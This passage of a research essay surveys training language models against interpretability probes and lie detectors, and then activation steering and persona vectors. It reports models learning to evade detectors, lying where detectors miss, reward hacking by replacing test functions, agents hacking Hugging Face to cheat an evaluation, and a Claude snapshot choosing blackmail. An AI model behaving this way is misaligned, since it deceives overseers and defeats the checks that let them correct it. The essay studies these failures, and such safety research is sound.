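| Preferences, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
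| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

When the loss included one probe, that probe lost some accuracy, and a new probe recovered it. In preference training, the probes stayed accurate. Oddly, detection worsened most in the run that never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish the two replies being compared.

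These results are weak, though. The researchers ran each setup once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that the model might still represent toxic thoughts while writing polite replies, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model has improved.

A later paper, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, also put probes in the loss and used them as the only signal for better behaviour. When the probes stayed fixed, their penalty fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers refitted the probes after every update, the models' behaviour changed. On MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, the honesty of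 Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Linear probes trained from scratch afterwards still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99.

In response to harmful requests, the models gave less harmful answers but explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" fajita dish, and many answers were garbled. The probe penalises a harmful state without specifying a good answer, so the model can satisfy it by misunderstanding the question. The honesty training didn't have this side effect, and the models' answers stayed coherent.

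Retraining the probe may matter mainly when gradients flow through it. Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained their probes periodically during reinforcement learning, and this made little difference to how often training produced honest models.

### Lie detectors that help label the data

A detector can also affect training one step earlier, by influencing which answers people mark as better. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) assumed that cheap labellers prefer a plausible lie to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise the lie. Their detector, a probe, flags suspicious answers and sends them to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and trained the detector on 5% of them.

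The scheme assigns a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. If the truth has value R₁ and the lie has value R₂, the simulated labeller prefers the truth with probability exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). It therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that can't tell which lies will be caught gets an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, for lying. When t is above one third, that is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth. So if models never adapted to the detector, even a poor one would be enough to make honesty more rewarding than lying.

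The models did adapt to their detectors. When trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method, against detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, they lied in over 85% of their answers. One model, trained with a detector that caught 57%, lied 93% of the time. Lying indiscriminately would have given it a reward of only 0.29, but nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, which means it had learned which lies the detector would miss. Many of these lies still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

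Detectors that caught over 90% of lies led to mostly honest models. The KL penalty mattered most at intermediate detection rates. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, models trained with a penalty weight β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers around 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of answers the model generates during training, kept deception under 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, because a model that doesn't try new answers has little chance to learn what the detector misses. Their starting model was also fairly honest, so staying close to it favoured honesty.

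*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports less undetected deception in larger models, although more capable models might be expected to exploit a detector better. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with one billion weights to 14% in one with 405 billion. When the detector was weaker, larger reward models learned the labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately, but the larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began. The main practical problem was false alarms. For the Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged over 30% of truthful answers.

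### When honest work pays

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 LessWrong post, compared ways of preventing reward hacking when Qwen3-4B trains on LeetCode programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Before this training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After training without any intervention, it hacked 79% of the time.

Penalising the answers that a probe flagged reduced the hacking rate to 0% in all three runs, even though the probe was right about only 80% of answers during training. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse. One run in three learned to hack, and the hacking rate averaged 15%. Discarding the answers that the probe flagged was less reliable than penalising them, and one run in three still learned to hack. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the hack during training and then removes the request,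 helped a little, but its results varied greatly between runs.

The probe's success didn't carry over to Wong and colleagues' larger follow-up, where most runs with a probe penalty ended in hacking. The most likely reason is that the earlier probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own first three runs, it prevented hacking in repeats of those runs and suppressed it in seven new ones, although the encoding drifted in the new ones. A developer could build such a probe only after seeing the hack.

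The follow-up also simulated monitors with random errors. Even at 70% accuracy, these did at least as well as real probes and judges that were equally or more accurate. A model can learn to exploit a real detector's mistakes because they tend to repeat, but it can't learn to exploit random ones. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work after a model is trained on it.

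Rewards in the LeetCode environment were 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and cancels the 3, hacking earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails earns 0.5, so on a problem the model can't solve, hacking earns more even when the monitor catches nine hacks in ten. Wong and colleagues estimate that honest attempts earn about 1.25 on average if the model solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten. At a 20% success rate, roughly where the model started, the same calculation gives 0.8, the same as hacking.

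Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. Without a monitor, every run hacked on a problem set that the model initially solved 20% of the time, while 60% of runs hacked on a set it initially solved 49% of the time. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Training twice as long on that set made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it.

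For training against a detector to make a model honest, honest answers must be both easy to find and well rewarded. Every question in Cundy and Gleave's data had a truthful answer available, but an undetected lie earned twice the reward of a truthful one. By contrast, when training rewards the behaviour a probe detects, models have no honest way to score well and can learn to evade the probe.

The same consideration may help explain why Goodfire's probes reduced hallucinations. A model can nearly always correct or withdraw a false claim, and it was rewarded for doing so. Wong and colleagues tested hallucination under a less favourable reward, which increased with the number of facts in a short biography as well as their accuracy. Under this reward, a probe penalty didn't reduce invention, and an improved version reduced it only slightly. The probe was also weaker. It caught 68% of the false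 content in its training data, but only about 30% of what the model invented once hacking was established.

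## Whether interpretability should be kept out of training

A developer who trains a model against a probe can no longer rely on that probe as independent evidence. For this reason, some AI safety researchers want developers to use interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, only to inspect models, never to train them.

The case against using interpretability in training has four premises. Its proponents argue that training on a measure makes it less reliable, and that internal states are the last independent check on a model once its behaviour and written reasoning have become unreliable. They also argue that no adequate check would replace internal states, and that developers would start using interpretability in training before anyone had shown it to be safe.

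### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, quotes Mowshowitz's 2025 definition in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. A model produces an output X by a method M, and a researcher uses a technique T to analyse M. Mowshowitz's rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." He argues that developers rely on T to discover misbehaviour, and that training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

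In a programming task, X is the finished code and M includes both the model's written reasoning and its activations. T could be a probe, or a second model that reads the reasoning. The rule therefore forbids rewarding the model for innocent-looking reasoning or for low probe scores. It allows a developer to run the probe throughout training, halt a run when the scores look bad, and reject a finished model that fails.

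Steering during training is a harder case. Mowshowitz defines the technique as training an AI "using interpretability techniques", which seems to include steering, but his objection applies less clearly because steering doesn't reward the model for a low reading. Neel Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind counts steering as using interpretability in training, along with putting a probe's score in the loss or the reward. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he objects to treating all of these as taboo. He doesn't know whether they would do more good than harm in training leading models, and wants experiments to find out.

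### Whether training weakens the measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes its unaligned thoughts harder to detect. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that intervening after training may not solve the problem either, because the network may reach the same result through related concepts that a probe missed.

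Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle how much of the change is improvement and how much is concealment. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the proportion depends on the training method. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to programming tasks, 16 of them hacks, and an accurate probe affects only the reward. Nearly all the answers that avoid the penalty do so by being honest, so training mostly strengthens honesty. If gradients flow through the probe instead, slightly rotating the activations is much easier than changing the behaviour, so the model learns concealment first.

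This reasoning works early in training but can fail later. Suppose that half of a model's answers are honest, 45% are hacks the probe catches and 5% are hacks it misses. Honest answers get an average reward of 0.5, because some attempts fail, while missed hacks get 1 and caught hacks get 0. We can roughly approximate training by multiplying each share by e^(kr), where r is the average reward for that type of answer and k is the amount of training, and then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%.

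| Amount of training (k) | Honest answers | Caught hacks | Missed hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 3 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 6 | 33% | 1% | 66% |

Honesty rises and then falls, but the share of answers that trigger the probe falls throughout, so a developer watching only the probe would see steady improvement. If honest work also earned a reward of 1, it would remain ten times as common as hacking that the probe misses, however long training continued.

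Nanda makes a similar point about interventions in general. Training usually finds the easiest way to score well. An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can score well only by defeating it, but if the model has another way to score well, the intervention only needs to be "more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". As evidence that this somewhat works, he cites his own work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts from the activations during training.

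He is more worried about methods that repeatedly retrain the probe, for example every 100 steps. With a fixed probe, the model only has to avoid that probe, and a new one can probably find the concept afterwards. A retrained probe follows the concept when it moves, so he thinks this method eventually trains the model to be unreadable by any probe. A commenter replied that a concept that has moved once will probably move again, but that this is no reason to expect it to become unreadable. The Zurich and Tübingen experiments support the commenter so far, because new linear probes still worked after constant refitting. However, the experiments used small models and far shorter training runs than a leading developer's.

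### A measure that reward cannot change

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right to oppose straightforward training on a language model's internal states. He makes an exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. But he thinks a system built more like a brain could avoid the obvious way for this training to fail.

Byrnes gives the example of compassion, in which someone can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing the friend. He infers that an innate reward system responds to activity in the person's learned model of the world, which would mean that human brains already train on a measurement of their own internal states.

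Byrnes argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways, which is why people don't learn to stop believing that their friends suffer. In his simplified model, a thought is a list of numbers b, and its appeal is a weighted sum w·b. Errors in prediction change how the brain forms b, whereas rewards change only w. For example, if b = (1, 2) and w = (0.5, −1), the thought has an appeal of −1.5. Reward can change w to (0.5, −2), which lowers the appeal to −3.5, but it can't make the thought more pleasant by changing the 2 in b to a 0. A language model lacks this separation because the same weights determine what it represents and what it does.

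In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes wrote that reward wouldn't directly create a deceptive plan that evades the alarm, but would make such a plan more common if it occurred by chance. A partly evasive plan could also lead to a fully evasive one in small steps. Byrnes thinks something similar happens in people, who find ways of relating to others that avoid an unpleasant innate reaction while still understanding what the others feel. So even if he is right about the brain, separating beliefs from desires removes only one of the ways that training can defeat a detector.

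It's also unclear how to build the separation into a language model. One commenter suggested letting the reward update only the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model worse. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model offers some of the same protection, since the reward can't change the activations that the probe reads. In the comments on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks four options from worst to best: sending gradients through the probe, using a probe in the reward, scoring with a frozen copy, and Byrnes's design.

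### Internal states as the last check

A model's activations produce its written reasoning, which helps produce its answer. A developer who trains on answers can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on both can still check the activations. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that training on internal states is different because it leaves no earlier stage to check. If bad behaviour disappears after such training, the developer may only have taught the model to hide it.

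Another commenter, responding to *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, proposed a way to compare training on a detector with keeping it as a test. Let each training run produce an aligned model with probability p_a, a misaligned model that the detector catches with probability p_c, or a misaligned model that it misses with probability p_u. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, the probability that this one is misaligned is

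p_u / (1 − p_c)

For example, if p_a is 0.3, p_c is 0.6 and p_u is 0.1, the probability is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Training on the detector is better only if it leaves less than a 25% chance of a misaligned model that passes. If training only taught the catchable models to evade the detector, that chance would be 70%. Training would have to align three-quarters of the catchable models to bring it down to 25%.

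Keeping the detector as a test also has drawbacks. With these numbers, the developer would need 2.5 full training runs on average, and if the training method caused the fault, every run might produce it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* also objects that the formula treats each model as entirely aligned or entirely misaligned, when a single model can have both good and bad tendencies.

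Nanda points out that all training uses an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on internal states. A comment under his post notes that many reward models already work like probes, because they compute a score as a weighted sum of a network's final activations. Goodfire's reward probes are fairly similar. But the commenters who defend a ban on training on internal states care less about the form of the reward than about which checks are left out of training.

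Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as that final check. In February 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he described Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments as experimental. Evidence that interpretability can detect at least one fault has since become stronger. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, along with probes that detect it in real time. The paper's main example of the danger is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. A detector for reward hacking would be worth keeping even without a general lie detector.

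### Whether another check could take its place

The most direct reply to the third premise is that interpretability includes many techniques. Nanda points out that if training breaks linear probes, more complex probes might still work, and if those fail, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) might. Training against a probe for one concept may also leave probes for other concepts intact. For instance, he expects little harm from using internal measurements to improve coding style, but thinks that using them to reduce reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect.

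Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a rule that permits some training on internal states. Developers may train on some measures of alignment if they reserve others for validation and never train on those or on anything remotely similar. The rule replaces Mowshowitz's ban on a whole category with a requirement to keep some good tests. Applying it depends on judging how similar two measures are, which is hard.

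Suppose two probes each catch 90% of a model's lies, and the developer trains against the first until the model tells only lies that probe misses. If the two probes make unrelated mistakes, the second will catch 90% of the remaining lies. If the second probe also misses half of the lies the first one misses, it will catch only 50%, and if their mistakes are identical, it will catch none. The probes' original accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a developer would have to look at the lies the first probe misses and count how many the second one catches. Even that count could be misleading, because training might change the activations in a way that makes both probes less accurate.

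Goodfire has suggested its own version of the split. It would use tools that need little compute during training, when every measurement adds to the compute required, and slower, more powerful ones to test the finished model. The testing tools could include activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model's internals. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools so far all rely on a shared assumption about how models represent concepts, so all of them could miss something that a model came to represent differently. Activation oracles can capture more complicated patterns, so Goodfire has more confidence in them as an independent test.

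This is a reasonable plan, but Goodfire itself calls such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. The third premise therefore holds for now but could become false as the tools improve.

### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Training without internal measurements also carries risks. Goodfire compares current training to an open-loop control system, one that acts without measuring its results along the way. Developers choose the data and rewards, train the model, test it and try again. They may discover an unintended lesson, such as emergent misalignment, only after training is over, and only if a test happens to reveal it.

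Goodfire wants developers to see what each piece of data would teach a model and choose what the model learns from it. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which have recognisable meanings. Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i, aᵢ(t) the strength of that feature at word position t, and g(t) the gradient at that position, with its sign reversed so that it points the way training would move the activations. The effect on the feature is approximately

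sᵢ = average over t of aᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

For example, suppose that for one word in a maths answer written in pirate-speak, the maths feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, the pirate feature has direction (0, 1) and strength 3, and g is (0.4, 0.5). The scores are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for maths and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for pirate-speak, so training on this word teaches the model pirate-speak almost twice as strongly as maths. A developer who wants only the maths can find the pirate features by their labels and use an algorithm that keeps the model from learning them. Goodfire would eventually like a language model with a constitution to examine every update and make these choices.

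This approach can only filter out lessons that the tool recognises, so the model would still learn unwanted lessons that were unlabelled or mislabelled. Goodfire says that its current methods shape relatively simple behaviours, and that the meanings of a model's components can drift during training.

This weakness is more serious if researchers can understand only a little of a large model. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire was optimistic in a 2026 blog post. He argued that a neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cars and cats because it was detecting a V shape common to both. The neuron had previously looked like evidence of hopeless complexity. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, also covers the sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called the idea little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment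 Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. If Hilton is even roughly right, Goodfire's method would leave most of what a leading model learns unfiltered.

### The burden of proof

The fourth premise concerns how companies behave. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that AI developers assume a useful technique is safe until someone shows that it causes concealment, which the commenter called "a completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". The commenter cited training against models' written reasoning as a precedent. Anthropic did this at first, and OpenAI continued to do it in one of its methods even after publishing evidence that it can lead models to conceal misbehaviour. A company might likewise adopt a probe that seemed to stop reward hacking, even though it had no uncompromised detector to confirm the result.

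Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for concealment, even if the company selling the technique never did. In his view, critics would also have to show either that the method had failed at its purpose or that it had broken a tool that mattered. That was easier to show for written reasoning, because anyone can read it and it has clearly proved useful. But his reply assumes that the evidence would arrive before companies depended on the method, and that they would then abandon a profitable technique, which the commenter had complained they don't do.

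Nanda also expected adoption to be slow because leading developers have highly optimised training systems, which he said would be a "massive pain" to change. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that adding a probe to the reward would be easier than adding one to the loss. By July 2026, Goodfire had announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and had used it to reproduce its own hallucination method. Companies may therefore be able to try the technique without building it themselves.

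### When training on internal states might be acceptable

The experiments and arguments so far suggest four conditions for training on internal states:

- No gradient passes through the measurement, which preferably reads a frozen copy of the model.
- The model can easily find honest behaviour, and that behaviour earns at least as much as evasion.
- The penalties for detection and for moving away from the original model are strong enough to keep evasion rare.
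- The developer reserves at least one good check that is unlike anything used in training.

Goodfire's training against hallucinations is a useful test. It meets the first condition because it uses a frozen copy. It mostly meets the second, since Gemma could easily correct or withdraw a false claim and was rewarded for doing so. The exception was when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, because keeping the claim was honest but earned less reward than correcting or withdrawing it.

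The evidence on the third condition is only indirect. The number of checkable claims and the benchmark scores barely changed, which suggests that the model was still similar to the original.

The experiment falls short on the fourth condition because the same Gemini system labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. People could check a sample of the answers against published sources, which would be a much more independent test and take modest effort.

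### OpenAI, Goodfire and the monitoring of written reasoning

In November 2026 the dispute over Goodfire's methods came to involve OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined the acquisition offer because it thought it could be more valuable in another role.

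In February, Nanda guessed that a leading developer would pay at most about $25 million for a method of using internal states in training, since it could rediscover the method itself. The reported price was for a whole company, including its staff and other research, so it doesn't refute his estimate. But it shows that demand for interpretability had become much stronger than his argument about reluctant developers might suggest.

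OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who named the forbidden technique, was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

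Monitoring and debugging a training run don't break his rule, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention rewarding a model for its internal readings. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes how a developer could use such readings without training on them. The developer tracks reward hacking with an internal probe and halts the run when the measure rises. The developer then finds the tasks responsible, repairs the loopholes and returns to a version of the model from before the hacking began. The probe never affects the reward. A form of hacking that the probe can't detect could still survive by chance, and repeating the process many times would favour it, but much more weakly than training directly on the probe's readings would.

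In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. Both changes make internal checks more valuable. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet, so developers may need internal checks before those checks are ready.

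Part of the OpenAI programme will examine how much of this warning sign remains. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's tasks is to establish whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its own safeguards.

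## Changing activations while the model runs

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training by steering its activations along a direction while it runs. No reward or loss depends on the result, so the model can't learn to evade anything. But the edit may miss the disposition the developer wanted to change, and it usually changes other behaviour too.

### The steering procedure

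The developer extracts a direction for the trait, for example by subtracting averages, and scales it to length 1. The next choices are a layer and a strength. Then, at every word position, the activation h at that layer becomes

h′ = h + α n v

where v is the direction, α is the strength and n is the average length of the activations at that layer. Because of n, a strength of 0.1 always means a push one-tenth as long as a typical activation, which makes strengths comparable between layers and models. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

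With the earlier toy flattery direction (0.6, 0.8), n = 5 and α = −0.4, the edit adds −2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−1.2, −1.6), so an activation of (3, 2) becomes (1.8, 0.4). The probe's weighted sum falls from 3.4 to 1.4. It would fall by 2 for any other activation, whatever the text is about.

Researchers find the layer and the strength by testing. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for the layers where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour and picked one near the middle of that range, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. They then found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. A second model usually scores the responses for the trait, and standard benchmarks show how much the edit has reduced the model's general ability.

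The method dates from 2023, when Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition and Zou and colleagues published a broader programme called representation engineering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how Turner's group took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later methods average over many examples, which gives more robust directions.

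### From a trait's description to a persona vector

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) use a version of Anthropic's automated pipeline for persona vectors on a small Llama model. For empathy, a Claude model wrote five pairs of system prompts (instructions given before the conversation). One prompt in each pair called for empathy and the other for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.

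The Llama model answered every question under all ten prompts, which produced 400 responses. A judge model rated each one for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the responses to empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and the responses to detached prompts that scored below 50, because responses that ignored the prompt would have blurred the difference between the two groups. They averaged the activations over the words of each response, then over the responses in each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

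Anthropic tested whether the resulting vectors predict behaviour by writing system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The "evil" vector was more active on prompts that led to evil responses, and it was active before the response began. The results were similar for the sycophancy and hallucination vectors. This is useful for monitoring, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts more or less asked for the trait. A vector that only tracked the request would also have predicted the response.

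The directions appear very early in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found usable ones after 0.22% of its pretraining. Those vectors still steered the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final versions (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Assistant training evidently changed how strongly the model expressed these traits more than how it represented them.

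### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Most studies of persona vectors cover a handful of traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models and sorted the traits by their scores on a 100-point scale. A trait is natural if the model already scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if its score starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is intractable if its score starts below 70 and steering barely changes it, or if the model doesn't produce the examples needed to extract a vector.

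| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Primary school teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 24 / 28 / 1 | 29 / 18 / 6 |

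The natural traits are mostly those that developers want, such as empathy and patience. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 therapist traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. Steering had its largest effects on traits like exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. So this method made a model worse more easily than it made it better, partly because scores for the good traits were already high.

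The label "natural" doesn't show whether a vector controls the trait. Testing that requires steering against each natural trait to see whether it weakens, which the researchers didn't do systematically. They also didn't compare their vectors with random ones, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own responses.

Adding a vector to a model's activations may induce a trait even when the model refuses to produce examples of it. When gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, Zeng and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 62, although the results varied greatly between responses.

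A developer who wants a whole character has to combine traits, which often fails. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B at full strength towards both traits at once in each of the 171 possible pairs of general traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of the pairs that weakened.

### "Desperate" and "calm" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

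*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences it. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, leaving out the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be apparent yet, and then subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes influenced the readings.

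Steering with the resulting directions changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering at a strength of 0.5 while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points with the "blissful" direction and lowered it by an average of 303 with the "hostile" direction. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the "blissful" shift and 15% after the "hostile" one.

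The team then ran the blackmail test on an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the released model rarely blackmails anyone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter article on the same study, reports that the snapshot blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting the "calm" vector produced responses such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

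Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage. A developer who counted only blackmail could mistake the second result for an improvement. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, so reducing an unpleasant emotion isn't always safer.

On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, adding "desperate" to the model's activations increased reward hacking, and adding "calm" reduced it. When "calm" was subtracted, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much as subtracting "calm", but in some cases the model's reasoning was composed and methodical, so someone checking it for signs of distress would have found none.

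### Directions that correlate with a trait without causing it

These experiments show that the directions affect behaviour, but not that they represent emotions. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that they may instead track the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left. People describe such situations in emotional language, and a story about a desperate character usually contains a desperate situation, so directions taken from stories can't separate the emotion from the situation. On this view, adding the "desperate" direction makes the model continue as if it were running out of options, which could explain why it cheated without sounding upset.

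Peiris also points to results from Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Steering towards positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while desperation readings tended to rise before reward hacking. In one episode, the readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. None of this is decisive, since people can also be reckless when happy or pleased with bad work. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on episodes in which the model hid what it was doing and other tools found strong signs of concealment. If the emotion readings stayed flat, steering towards calm would probably do little about concealment.

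A direction can also respond to the right concept without influencing the behaviour in question. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and two internal features for green were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing, because it mainly fed later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use.

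The same thing happened with desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several similar-looking desperation features, only one made the model commit blackmail when the researchers added it. That feature fed into later features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it.

Such connections help only modestly to identify the causal feature in advance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates in ten groups of similar features, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds. A developer still has to steer with a direction to find out what it does.

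### The assistant axis

Developers may care more about whether a model stays in character than about any one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activation for each. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the models' default character, a helpful assistant. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

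Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally identified itself as Qwen, but with this steering it identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models harder to jailbreak with role-play.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in long conversations. The three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness. The researchers call this persona drift, although a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. In one conversation, a user said their relatives were worried about them, and Qwen replied that the user was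 "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

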